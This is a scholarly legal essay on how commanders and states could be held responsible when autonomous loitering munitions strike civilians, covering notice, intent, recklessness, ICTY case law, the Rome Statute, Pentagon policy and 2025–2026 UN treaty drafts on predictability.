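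The standard is possible to meet because it does not require commanders to foresee every mistake, including the first of a kind that nobody suspected. Jenks accepts that nobody would be criminally liable for a weapon's first accident if nobody could reasonably have foreseen its behaviour, and points out that the law treats human mistakes similarly. The usual objection to "should have known" is that it lets courts convict negligent commanders of very serious crimes. Robinson (2020), in *The Genius of Command Responsibility*, takes this objection seriously but defends the standard, arguing that such commanders can be culpable enough to justify the conviction.

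### A strike without a crime

Even with a different knowledge test, there would be no underlying crime, because a machine lacks a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest two ways around this problem. The first is to say that a weapon can have the necessary mental state, because its sensors make it aware of its circumstances and its code can make it virtually certain that an attack will destroy the target.

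Even if a court accepted that a weapon can be a subordinate, command responsibility would not cover the most likely errors. A loitering munition might dive on a truck carrying sheet metal because its software has labelled the truck as an armoured vehicle. A soldier who attacked the truck because of the same honest mistake would usually not be committing a war crime.

Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the second way, treating the harmful act alone as the crime. They point out that a commander must intervene before a crime is complete, and need not know who will commit it. They also argue that a commander who fails to stop a mentally impaired soldier from killing civilians is still responsible, even though the soldier is not culpable.

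Spadaro replies that excuses of this kind are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind. The comparison is also weak because an impaired soldier may well intend to kill the people he shoots, and the law excuses him for a different reason, while the munition had no intent to attack civilians. If the act alone were enough, commanders could also be criminally responsible for their soldiers' honest mistakes, which would greatly change the law.

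The ICTY's appeal judges came close to deciding the question in the case of Naser Orić, who commanded Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica. Captors there beat Serb detainees in 1992 and 1993, some of them to death, and in 2006 the trial judges sentenced Orić to two years in prison for failing to prevent murder and cruel treatment. They identified only one culpable subordinate, Atif Krdžić, the head of the military police. Krdžić had not physically committed the crimes, and the trial judges never determined on what legal basis he was guilty.

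The appeal judges therefore reversed the convictions in July 2008. According to the ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary For Naser Orić* (2008), they had no doubt that grave crimes had occurred, but the prosecution also had to prove that a subordinate bore criminal responsibility. The passage reproduced in IRMCT's *Subordinate's criminal responsibility* requires that proof "beyond reasonable doubt". Buchan and Tsagourias correctly cite the same judgment to show that a commander need not know exactly who the perpetrators are, but the judges still required that there be culpable subordinates.

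*Orić* concerned people, and no court has yet ruled on whether a machine can be a subordinate. The ICTY's judgments also do not bind the ICC. Even so, a court would be unlikely to find that a munition meets the *Orić* requirement, because a munition cannot bear criminal responsibility. The Rome Statute requires judges to construe the definitions of crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy, and the argument for treating weapons as subordinates is an analogy with soldiers.

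### The superior's own omission

Some lawyers would avoid the difficulty by changing what the commander is guilty of. Command responsibility can be read as making the commander share in the subordinate's crime, which requires that someone else committed it. It can also be read as a separate offence of neglecting the duty to prevent or punish crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the second reading, which makes the subordinate's guilty mind seem less important.

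The ICTY's judgments differ on whether commanders are responsible for their own omission or for their subordinates' crimes. Trial judges in the *Halilović* case called command responsibility "responsibility for an omission" and said that the commander does not share the subordinates' responsibility. But in *Kordić*, the ICTY described it as "a type of imputed responsibility", which suggests that the law attributes the subordinates' crimes to the commander. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders responsible "for" their forces' crimes. *New court same division* concludes that current law supports the first reading but recommends changing to the second.

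The choice also matters for sentencing. Meloni (2007) noted that a commander might be convicted of an omission instead of, say, a crime against humanity, which could considerably affect the sentence, as in Orić's case before the appeal. The judges in *Halilović* thought courts should still weigh the omission against the gravity of the subordinates' crimes.

The second reading does not fully solve the problem for weapons, because it still depends on a subordinate's crime. The judges in *Halilović* held commanders responsible "because of the crimes committed by" their subordinates. If the munition has not committed a crime, the commander has not failed in the duty to prevent one.

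Legislators could fill the gap more directly by making it an offence to neglect the supervision of an autonomous weapon if civilians die as a result. In *How Command Responsiblity Got So Complicated* (Opinio Juris, 2012), Robinson notes that national systems can adopt the separate-offence reading. A national offence about weapons could go further and not require a subordinate's crime. Prosecutors would then not need to call the munition a subordinate, though they might still have to prove that the commander had notice of the danger.

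### The operator as subordinate

Command responsibility already covers a commander who has notice that an operator may use the munition to kill civilians and takes no reasonable steps to prevent it. More often, an operator would want to hit tanks and be careless about the risk of hitting trucks. Suppose the operator doesn't know about the 4% error rate at dusk, and the munition kills a family in a truck. Spadaro argues that the operator may not have committed a war crime the first time the weapon malfunctions, in which case the commander has no crime to answer for. But the incident puts both of them on notice. If the operator later uses the same faulty weapon with the necessary state of mind, the commander could be responsible for failing to prevent the crime.

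How much the operator must know depends on the crime and the court. For crimes that require intent and knowledge under the Rome Statute, the ICC has demanded virtual certainty about future consequences. Additional Protocol I covers "wilful" attacks on civilians, and the ICRC interprets "wilful" in its commentary to include recklessness.

Suppose the operator has now read the test report, and a drone shows only civilian trucks on the road. If the munition has an independent 4% chance of misidentifying each truck, the chance that it attacks at least one is about 80% when it encounters 40 trucks and over 99.9% when it encounters 200. With 40 trucks, an operator who launches may be reckless, but an 80% chance is hardly virtual certainty. With 200, virtual certainty is much easier to argue, though the defence would still say that the operator was looking for tanks and did not direct an attack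 at civilians.

The commander must also have notice of the operator's conduct. In *Orić*, the appeal judges held that knowing about crimes and knowing about a person's criminal conduct are "distinct matters", although a court can sometimes infer one from the other. A commander who learns of three burnt trucks knows that something is wrong, but the cause might be the software. The commander would have reason to suspect the operator if launch logs showed that the operator kept ignoring a ban on dusk missions, or if a colleague complained that the operator deletes protected sites from the munition's map. A commander who investigates the trucks properly would ask for the logs anyway.

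If the commander has read the test report and keeps it from the operator, the operator may launch the munition in good faith and commit no crime. Command responsibility then fails because it requires a crime by a subordinate. A prosecutor would have to argue instead that the commander is directly responsible for ordering the mission, or for committing a crime through an innocent person, a form of liability the Rome Statute expressly recognizes.

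### What must be predictable, and when

The type of predictability that matters depends on whose conduct the commander is responsible for:

| Subordinate | What the commander needs notice of | What must be predictable | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition, if the law were extended | A risk that it will attack unlawfully | The kind of error, and roughly how often it occurs in that place | From planning until the last moment anyone can stop it |
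| The operator | A risk that the operator will use it criminally | The operator's conduct, and the munition's effects as the operator understands them | Before the operator launches it |
| Nobody, because the operator is innocent and a machine does not count | Nothing, since command responsibility does not apply | Nothing, for this purpose | Never, for this purpose |

If the munition were a subordinate, an alarming test report could be enough to give the commander notice, as in *Strugar*. If the operator is the subordinate, the weapon often has to be much more predictable. The commander still needs only alarming information, but the operator must have had a guilty mind, which for some crimes means being virtually certain of what the munition would do. An error rate can therefore be high enough to alarm the commander but too low to show that the operator had a guilty mind.

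Unpredictability can still protect a commander under existing law, though not quite in the way Human Rights Watch described. When a munition fails rarely and in no known pattern, the operator is unlikely to have the state of mind for a war crime. Without that state of mind, the case against the commander fails regardless of notice. An operator who launches the munition deliberately to kill civilians has that state of mind even if the software is erratic, and the commander needed to foresee the operator's intention rather than the munition's failure.

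The commander's duty also depends on when notice arrives. A commander who learns of an operator's criminal plan only after the strike can no longer prevent the crime, but must still have it investigated or punished. According to the judgments in the Case Matrix Network's digest, a commander who had notice beforehand and did nothing cannot make up for it by punishing the operator later. If the law were extended to the munition, patching it after the strike would presumably not make up for failing to act on the test report before launch.

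## Whether knowing that a weapon is unpredictable is itself notice

In 2015 Human Rights Watch argued that unpredictable weapons could leave commanders without notice of unlawful acts. Critics can reply that commanders usually know when a weapon is unpredictable, so they cannot plead ignorance. A commander has notice of the danger if testers have measured the weapon's failure rate and reported it. If nobody knows the failure rate, the commander knows that too and should not launch the weapon.

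Heller comes close to this reply in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* with the phrase "predictable unpredictability". Heller argues that operators could hardly plead ignorance if they kept using a weapon they knew had behaved unpredictably before, especially if its behaviour had violated the law of war. This argument applies only to weapons with a bad record, not to a new weapon that nobody has tested properly. Pacholska (2022) goes further in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, endorsing the view that people who cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets cannot meet their duty of distinction. Taken literally, this would rule out artillery too, since no gunner can be certain that every shell will land on a lawful target. The view is plausible only if "foresee" means having good grounds for confidence.

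### If the commander knows the failure rate

Even when a measured failure rate gives the commander notice, launching may still be lawful after a proper inquiry. Suppose a munition has a 0.1% chance of striking civilians on each launch. The commander inquires and learns that no safer weapon is available and that the search area cannot avoid the road. If the target is a rocket launcher that is firing on a town, few people would call the launch wrongful, because the commander had a good reason to take a known risk.

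In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) explain how people can knowingly run a risk without anyone being to blame when the harm occurs. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", a required degree of reliability that balances the cost of a stronger bridge against the expected losses from a collapse. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, the engineer, the inspector and the drivers may all have done their jobs. For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product is reliable enough. If regulators accept that one in 1,000 patients who take the malaria drug mefloquine will hallucinate, only a count across many patients can show that the drug exceeds this limit. Simpson and Müller think the manufacturer may be responsible for the harm without being to blame for it.

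By the same reasoning, one wrong strike by a munition with a 0.1% failure rate does not show that the commander did anything wrong. But the comparison with medicine is imperfect, because patients take mefloquine for their own benefit, whereas a family driving past a battlefield gains nothing from the munition and has not agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller recognise this difficulty, and their central moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. Failures are also harder to count in war, because a health service can collect reports of side effects, but an army may never learn what its munitions hit behind enemy lines.

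### If nobody knows the failure rate

Every commander knows that software has faults, that some shells fail to explode and that soldiers under stress can commit crimes. If this general awareness counted as notice, every commander would have notice of every possible crime, and prosecutors would never have to prove notice. The tribunals avoided that result in *Bagilishema* and *Krnojelac* by requiring some information about the accused's own subordinates and the kind of offence. A commander who has been told only that "learned systems are unpredictable" has far less information than the tribunals required.

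A court could reasonably find that a commander had notice if the commander knew of a specific gap in a weapon's testing, although none has ruled on the point. Suppose a commander wants to launch a munition over a road full of refugees, and the test report shows that the testers tried it only on an empty range. The commander then knows that nobody has checked how it responds to vehicles like those on the road. The ICRC commentary that the ICTY cited in *Čelebići* lists troops' level of training as a possible source of notice. A platoon that nobody has taught how to treat prisoners is a cause for concern even if it has never harmed one, and a munition that nobody has tested around vehicles is similar.

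Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* compares commanders of autonomous weapons with the superiors of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had said four times at an earlier mental-health screening that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he had also told his battalion commander, so his superiors had extremely alarming information about him. The case is a good reason to blame commanders who ignore a known danger, but it does not show that commanders have notice when they merely don't know how a new recruit will behave.

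Schieman's more useful example here is the US Navy's Captor mine, in service from the late 1970s, which listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at them. Schieman does not estimate its error rate, but argues that whatever the rate was, the Navy had to place the mines where they endangered civilian ships as little as the military aim allowed. The same reasoning applies to a loitering munition. If there is only a 0.1% chance that any civilian will enter the search area, the chance of striking one cannot exceed 0.1%, however bad the software is. An unknown failure rate therefore does not always rule out a launch, and in an empty desert the commander may not need to know the rate.

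The critics are mostly right that the commander should not launch where there are civilians, but this follows from the rules of attack rather than the law of notice. If the commander inquires and gets no answer, launching would be an indiscriminate attack in the ICRC's view, though not necessarily a crime.

### What the commander must have intended or known

A commander who orders a launch has acted, so a prosecutor could allege direct responsibility without having to show that a subordinate committed a crime. In Ohlin (2016), in *The Combatant's Stance*, the weapon is an instrument through which the commander commits the crime, and it does not matter whether the weapon counts as a responsible agent. The main difficulty is proving the commander's state of mind. Three states of mind are relevant:

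- **Intent**, in its strictest sense, means wanting to attack civilians.
- **Knowledge** of a result, under article 30 of the Rome Statute, means being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The ICC has interpreted this as virtual certainty.
- **Recklessness** means being aware of a serious risk and running it without adequate reason. Lawyers in continental Europe use a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a possible result and decides to go ahead regardless.

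Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge "unless otherwise provided", and counts virtual certainty about a consequence as intent. Ohlin describes an unresolved dispute over whether recklessness could ever be enough. Some scholars trained in continental law treat *dolus eventualis* as a form of intent, while lawyers trained in the common law usually do not. Others argue that "unless otherwise provided" allows lower standards from customary law. The ICC's standard for attacks on civilians may be even stricter, because the Statute defines the crime as "intentionally directing attacks" against them. Bo cites a 2008 decision in the *Katanga* case for the view that this requires direct intent. On that view, a commander who aims at a tank does not commit this crime even if civilian deaths are virtually certain. Launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive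 civilian harm is a separate crime.

The ICTY applied a less demanding standard to Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo and sniped at and shelled its civilians for nearly two years. In 2003, the trial judges followed the ICRC's commentary and held that the ban on "wilful" attacks in Additional Protocol I covers recklessness but not mere negligence. The appeal judges upheld this reading in 2006. The trial judges also wrote that the attacker must have been aware, or should have been aware, that the victims were civilians. But because Galić's troops attacked the city's inhabitants day after day, the judges did not need to decide how much risk a commander may accept.

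### Three launches

Suppose a commander launches one munition at enemy armour near a road, without wanting to hurt civilians. The table gives the likely findings if it kills some:

| What the prosecutor must prove | 0.1% chance of striking civilians | 10% chance | Unknown chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander wanted to strike civilians | No | No | No |
| The commander was virtually certain that it would happen | No | No | No |
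| The commander was reckless | Very unlikely | Possibly, depending on the target's importance and the alternatives | Possibly, if the commander knew of civilians nearby and of a specific gap in testing |

Under the ICC's standards, therefore, the commander would very probably be acquitted in all three cases. Under *Galić*, a commander who accepts a 10% risk to destroy one parked, empty supply truck could well be guilty. If the target is a launcher firing on a town and no other weapon can reach it, a conviction seems much less likely.

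If each launch has an independent 10% chance of striking civilians, fifty launches have a 99.5% chance of striking them at least once. At 0.1% per launch, 5,000 launches have a 99.3% chance. But virtual certainty about a whole campaign cannot by itself make a general guilty, because any long bombing campaign is virtually certain to kill some civilians, and the rules of war permit some foreseen incidental deaths, subject to proportionality. Deaths from misidentification fit less easily into this category, since the munition aims at the civilians' own truck. A court might treat fifty launches that each carry a 10% risk of misidentification differently from fifty accurate bombs that each endanger bystanders.

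Knowledge can be harder to prove when the chance of striking civilians is uncertain. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a munition strikes civilians in 0.1% of launches or in 20%. For one launch, the overall chance is about 10%, the same as with a known rate of 10%. Over fifty launches, the chance of striking civilians at least once is about 52%, compared with 99.5% at the known rate, because the munition may well have the 0.1% rate. But if the first launch strikes civilians, the odds that the munition has the 20% rate rise to about 200 to one. A commander who learns of that strike and launches again can no longer claim to be unsure which rate applies. This supports Heller's point about operators who keep using a weapon after it has gone wrong.

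A commander who never thinks about the risk is careless but not reckless, because recklessness requires awareness. An officer who asks for the test results may therefore be easier to convict than one who does not. *Galić* might slightly reduce the advantage of not asking, since its "should have been aware" standard applies to the victims' civilian status. But the judges in that case were thinking of people who look at a target and decide whether to fire, and nobody looks at the target before an autonomous munition strikes it.

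Ohlin thinks that recklessness will be the usual case and that international law handles it badly. National systems generally distinguish murder from manslaughter, but international law has no lesser offence for a commander who ran an unjustified risk. A court would have to either acquit that commander or convict them under the same label as someone who deliberately massacred civilians. Ohlin would prefer to create a new offence of recklessly committing an international crime, but he doubts that the ICC's member states would adopt one.

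### Responsibility for what nobody controls

In *Killer Robots*, a paper on the ethics of war, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. It identified them correctly, and its orders were clear. Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander for a decision the machine made for its own reasons, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. But Sparrow also holds that respect for enemies requires somebody to answer for their deaths. Sparrow accepts that some accidents leave nobody responsible, but argues that an army may not use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

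This argument is strongest for machines far more sophisticated than a loitering munition. Sparrow thinks ordinary "fire and forget" weapons raise no new ethical questions. A munition that misidentifies sheet metal as armour has not chosen its own ends in a sense that would relieve the people who launched it of responsibility.

Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's conclusion about commanders even for sophisticated machines, which they compare to child soldiers. An adult who arms a child is responsible for the resulting deaths precisely because the child's judgement is unreliable. Likewise, knowing that a machine may behave unpredictably is a reason to blame the person who deploys it. This reply is convincing, provided the person knew, or could have found out, how unreliable the machine was.

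Schieman agrees that commanders should bear the burden, and answers the complaint that this may be unfair with "so much the worse for fairness". Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. That might satisfy Sparrow's demand that somebody answer for the deaths, and it could make a general more careful. But a criminal court could not convict the general of murder merely for promising to take the blame.

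Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, would judge a commander by whether the decision to launch was reasonable. A court would ask how many features of the battlefield the weapon could assess and how accurately, how quickly conditions were changing, and whether the weapon's settings suited the place. They add that the longer it has been since a human last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of unexpected results and the less reasonable the launch. For example, a commander who has spent a week observing when civilians use a road would have better grounds to launch today than in a month, when they may be travelling at different hours.

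Schmitt and Thurnher also write that operators commit the war crime of indiscriminate attack if they use a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants where the two are intermingled. This is a fairly clear case of knowing that a weapon is unsuitable. The case is less clear if the weapon distinguishes them correctly nine times out of ten. Their conclusion that "any recklessness" will lead to accountability under existing law also seems too optimistic. The Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, and Ohlin shows that it is doubtful whether recklessness is enough at the ICC.

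The law professor Peter Margulies proposes a standard of "dynamic diligence", under which commanders would keep checking, after the first launch, whether the weapon complies with the law. They would also adjust how people work with it and limit the duration, area and expected civilian harm of its missions. This is a good way to deal with an unknown failure rate, because each mission can provide new information. However, it cannot help the victims of the first failure, and it works only if someone can find out what the weapon hit.

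### Heller and Bo on honest mistakes

Heller accepts that some wrongful strikes will leave nobody criminally responsible, but finds the problem "significantly overstated". A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for an enemy tank is also not guilty of a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. Heller therefore considers accountability a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if they produce more such cases than soldiers do. Heller makes the same argument about command responsibility. It may be impossible to prove that a commander had the necessary knowledge before a subordinate's first crime, whether the subordinate used an autonomous weapon or a rifle. After that crime, it is much harder for the commander to deny that knowledge.

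The comparison with soldiers is fair for faults that nobody suspected, but it works less well once testers have measured a fault. Because the soldier believed that the ambulance was a tank, he is not guilty. A commander who knows that the munition has a 10% chance of striking civilians accepts that risk without any mistaken belief about the truck it hits. In a footnote, Heller allows for a "rare exception" where the operator was aware that the machine might malfunction. If armies test their weapons properly and pass on the results, this exception could become the usual case.

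Heller also argues that involving many people can make it easier to find someone responsible. In one example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about this weakness, but the programmer did, so Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But as Ohlin points out, an accomplice needs a principal who committed the crime, and here the officer is innocent. A prosecutor would do better to argue that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent person, and would still have to prove that the programmer had the required state of mind.

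Bo's 2025 reply accepts that war already leaves many mistakes unpunished, but denies that this is inevitable or that it excuses new gaps in responsibility. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's study of how responsibility disappears in ordinary strikes. The analyst may feel pressure from the commander to underestimate civilian casualties. The commander relies on information that seemed good, and everyone blames a flaw somewhere else. Software adds more places where the flaw could be. The people who chose the training images, set the threshold for attack or approved the weapon may each have contributed to a strike that looks like one honest mistake.

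Bo also warns that courts might convict the wrong person. Studies of aviation accidents found that pilots were still blamed even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A court that by default blamed whoever pressed the launch button could repeat this error. Bo expects war crimes law to move from punishing intended attacks towards punishing failures of supervision, with guilt depending on whether the risk was foreseeable and understandable. That would make error rates and test reports central evidence. But as of 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system.

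Heller is right that a ban needs a better justification than an accountability gap that already exists. But comparing soldiers with machines takes more than counting unpunished mistakes. Punishing one soldier does not stop another from making a different mistake, whereas correcting one fault in shared software could prevent thousands of wrong strikes. This strengthens Bo's case for holding people responsible when they knowingly leave such a fault in place.

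### A crime, an honest mistake or a breach by the state

A civilian death can have at least three legal outcomes. If the commander accepted a 10% risk to refugees for almost no military advantage, the attack may be punishable as a crime, though perhaps not at the ICC. If the commander checked everything feasible and the munition then failed in a way nobody had reason to suspect, the death is an honest mistake. If the commander carelessly did not read the test report or use a reconnaissance drone, a prosecutor might be unable to prove direct responsibility, but the state would still be answerable for the failure to take precautions.

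A state is responsible when it breaches its obligations through conduct that the law attributes to it, even if no individual is guilty. Pacholska argues that a decision to use an autonomous weapon is easy to attribute to the state because commanders act as its organs. *Mind the Gap* also accepted that assigning responsibility to the state that used the weapon would be relatively easy.

It is less clear whether an honest and reasonable mistake is a breach at all. Pacholska imagines villagers with machetes fleeing towards a military base at night and ignoring warnings. If a defensive gun flags them as a threat, sentries agree and the commander authorises fire, Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that the state has broken no rule. In 2005 a claims commission reached a similar conclusion about Eritrea, finding considerable evidence that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but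 no proof that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Other scholars think the rule of distinction has no mental element, so an honest and reasonable mistake can still breach it. There are few cases on either side.

If the gun instead fires on the villagers without the sentries' confirmation, Pacholska finds a breach, because the army did not do everything feasible to verify the target. That finding depends on whether there was time to ask the sentries. If there was not, it is harder to see why the state should be responsible in one case but not the other.

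A state's responsibility also depends on the type of fault. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses it. But a state that overlooked a design failure could be responsible for not reviewing the weapon properly. If a weapon attacks trucks in winter because its developers trained its image recogniser on summer photographs, the fault is much closer to a design failure than to a mechanical malfunction. The state could therefore be responsible even if the commander who launched the weapon had no warning.

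A reasonable mistake or an excusable malfunction could still leave the victims' families with no claim. States often make voluntary payments in such cases without admitting any breach. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would require states to compensate victims. Ohlin describes the proposal as a way to fill the gap left by criminal law, which rarely punishes negligence. If the state had to pay for accidents even when no one was at fault, families would not need to prove what the commander knew or how predictable the weapon was. The state would also have a financial reason to find and fix the weapon's defects, though a rich state might decide that paying compensation was cheaper.

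## Treaty drafts and military rules on predictability and commanders' understanding

Human Rights Watch's last open question in 2015 was whether a commander's liability would depend on how well he or she understood programming and autonomy. Under the existing tests for notice, it should depend on this only a little. A court asks what information the commander had, or under the Rome Statute should have had, and whether that information called for an inquiry. A warning that the munition attacks one civilian truck in 25 at dusk would alarm even a commander who knows nothing about programming, and Buchan and Tsagourias do not accept a lack of technical expertise as an excuse.

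Technical understanding matters more when the information is technical. Suppose the munition's manual mentions that developers trained the software on photographs taken in summer. A reader could infer that the software may perform differently in winter, but only if they knew that engines stand out more against cold ground. The ICTY's judges said that courts must consider a superior's specific situation, so a court might well acquit an infantry officer who read the note but missed its significance. If the army had taught the officer this fact about engines, the same note would probably be enough to give notice.

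### What a commander has to understand

To use the loitering munition responsibly, a commander has to know what it attacks, whether anyone can stop it after launch, and which civilian vehicles it confuses with its targets, in what conditions and roughly how often. The commander also has to know enough about local traffic to judge whether those vehicles are likely to be there. The commander doesn't need to know programming, but someone who understands the software has to describe its failures in terms that an officer can act on.

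Kwik and van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic Fog of War*, doubt that this is always possible. They argue that armies have the strongest incentives to automate complex tasks in messy surroundings, where developers tend to resort to opaque models. If nobody can foresee or explain what such a model will do, commanders cannot meet key requirements of the law of war, and using a fully opaque system could be unlawful. Kwik and van Engers want states to make software interpretable during development, even though this may reduce performance somewhat.

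Their concern is most justified when a weapon is used in untested conditions. When the conditions match the tests, the number of errors in those tests gives a commander most of the information that notice requires, however opaque the software is.

Wood is more sceptical about explanations. In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), Wood argues that they mainly help the people who design and repair a system, do much less for its users, and can even do harm by making users think that an explainable system is unlikely to be wrong. This seems right for a commander about to launch. A hurried officer might be reassured to read on the screen that a truck matched a personnel carrier because of its flat metal sides.

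Explanations can still help a commander who never reads them. For example, an engineer who learns from one that the software relies heavily on engine heat can write "do not use below freezing" in the manual.

### Who has to tell the commander

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, would put most of the burden on the people who develop and buy the weapon. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), he argues that once a weapon selects its own targets, development and procurement replace the battlefield as the decisive stage for complying with the law. Commanders normally assume that the army has trained its soldiers to follow the law before sending them to war. Officials who approve an autonomous weapon would have to provide similar assurance about it, and would be held responsible if they were wrong.

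These officials have the engineers and the test ranges, so we can reasonably expect more of them, but they do not know the roads where the weapon will be used. If a munition wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles, civilian vehicles would make up about 1% of its targets on a road at the front and 51% on a road behind it. A commander could not learn from a procurement office's certificate which kind of road he was dealing with. An unconditional certificate might weaken the case for notice, because the commander could say that experts had declared the weapon safe. A certificate that ruled out use at dusk, in snow and on roads with little military traffic would strengthen that case.

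The US Department of Defense divides responsibility in a similar way. The current version of its directive on autonomy in weapons dates from January 2023, and the department's 2026 contract with OpenAI cites that version. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. Testers must establish that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions from an operator.

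The directive also requires training that teaches operators and commanders a weapon's capabilities and limits. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a person's approval for every strike. An officer who ignored the training would have a hard time pleading ignorance. But these are internal rules, so breaking them is not in itself an international crime. Training also does not replace the test results, especially after a software update.

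Many governments and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons but disagree about what it means. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, focuses on the commander rather than the weapon and proposes to define the term using the law of command responsibility, which already deals with how much control commanders need over soldiers who make their own decisions.

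On this model, a lack of notice would count against using the weapon. A commander who cannot learn how a munition fails lacks the kind of control the law expects over a platoon, and so should not launch it. Spadaro's objection that a weapon is not a subordinate is weaker here, because Miller's definition borrows only a standard of control and does not require a court to find that the munition committed a crime. But the definition still doesn't settle how much knowledge is enough, and the rules for soldiers don't specify an acceptable error rate.

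### How limits on use make effects easier to anticipate

A commander can also make a weapon's effects easier to anticipate by restricting what it does autonomously. In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS text recommended that states limit a weapon's autonomous attacks by target type, duration, geographical area and number. Its recommendation on learning in use serves the same purpose. Each limit reduces the number of situations the commander has to foresee, but each also has a military drawback.

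Area probably makes the most difference. Suppose a busy road runs through the munition's 100-square-kilometre search area, so that it would meet 200 civilian vehicles, and it wrongly flags 1% of such vehicles. If it finds no armour first, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If the commander instead confines it to 20 square kilometres of woodland, where a reconnaissance drone has seen only two civilian vehicles, the chance falls to about 2%. Even if the error rate were unknown, the commander would know that very few civilians were in danger. But the munition could not attack a tank anywhere else, and an enemy who works out where the munitions search will keep armour on the road.

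Limits on duration are less straightforward. Suppose the area is empty at launch, after which six civilian vehicles and two tanks arrive in an average hour, at random. The munition detects 95% of tanks and attacks the first vehicle that it flags:

| Time in the air | Chance of attacking a tank | Chance of attacking a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 83% | 2.6% |
| Ten minutes | 27% | 0.9% |

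The shorter flight is safer, but about 3% of the strikes hit civilian vehicles in both cases. If the army launches three times as many munitions to make up for the tanks it misses, the danger to civilians is as high as with the longer flight. The shorter flight does allow decisions to rest on more recent information, provided somebody checks the area again before each launch. The last check is then never more than ten minutes old, whereas in an hour a column of refugees could arrive and invalidate the calculation.

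Narrowing the target profile can eliminate a known error. If the munition confuses trucks carrying sheet metal with personnel carriers, the army can delete personnel carriers from the profile and leave only tanks. But the munition would then no longer attack enemy infantry in real personnel carriers.

In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC again wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. This restriction would make a target's legal status easier to anticipate, because that status is unlikely to change between launch and strike, but it would not improve the software's ability to recognise a target.

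A limit on the number of attacks caps the harm but doesn't make the first mistake less likely. A single loitering munition has this limit built in, because it destroys itself when it strikes. If fifty munitions shared a fault, a rule that they all pause after three strikes would reduce the worst outcome from fifty burnt civilian trucks to three. The same rule would let most of a column of twenty tanks escape during the pause. Letting them escape is justified only if somebody can find out what the first three munitions hit.

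Preventing a munition from learning in use keeps the test report accurate, because the commander launches the same weapon that the testers examined. But if the enemy adopts a new camouflage net, the munition cannot adapt until engineers update the software and test it, which could mean weeks of poor performance in a fast-moving war. Still, missing tanks is a more predictable failure than attacking an unknown set of vehicles.

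These limits can also give commanders notice. If a manual says a munition should search for no more than ten minutes after the last drone check, a commander who sets it to search for an hour knows that the mission is outside the conditions the munition's makers considered safe. A prosecutor could show that the commander had reason to ask questions without having to explain image recognition.

### The dispute over "predictable"

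The December 2025 text, which did not contain the word "predictable", would have prohibited using autonomous weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This wording concerns a weapon's effects in a particular place. A mine could pass the test in a strait that only warships use, even if nobody knows which ship will set it off. A munition that behaves very consistently could still fail if it were used above a road full of refugees.

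The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July, according to the list of documents from UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. According to the ICRC, the draft kept the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate. It also restored a reference to predictability, adding that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions should be "adequately predictable and reliable", and required traceability and explainability.

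The new requirement concerned the weapon itself, wherever it was used. The ICRC thought the two provisions belonged together because both implemented the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It urged governments to keep both, along with testing in realistic and variable environments.

The word "adequately" had disappeared from the version that governments discussed at the final session, which began on 31 August. The automatic United Nations transcript of one meeting that week records several requests to put it back:

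| Position | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Keep the requirement without a qualifier | Mexico, Panama, Peru, Spain, Ukraine |
| Add "adequately" or "sufficiently" | Australia, France, Japan, Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Questioned what standard the words set | United Arab Emirates |
| Spread the substance across other provisions | Utrecht University, also speaking for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security |

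France and the United Arab Emirates did not speak in this part of the meeting, but other delegations referred to their positions. Supporters of the requirement had somewhat different reasons. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with humanitarian law. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with increasingly autonomous drones, thought the requirement was common sense because any responsible commander would want a reliable and predictable weapon.

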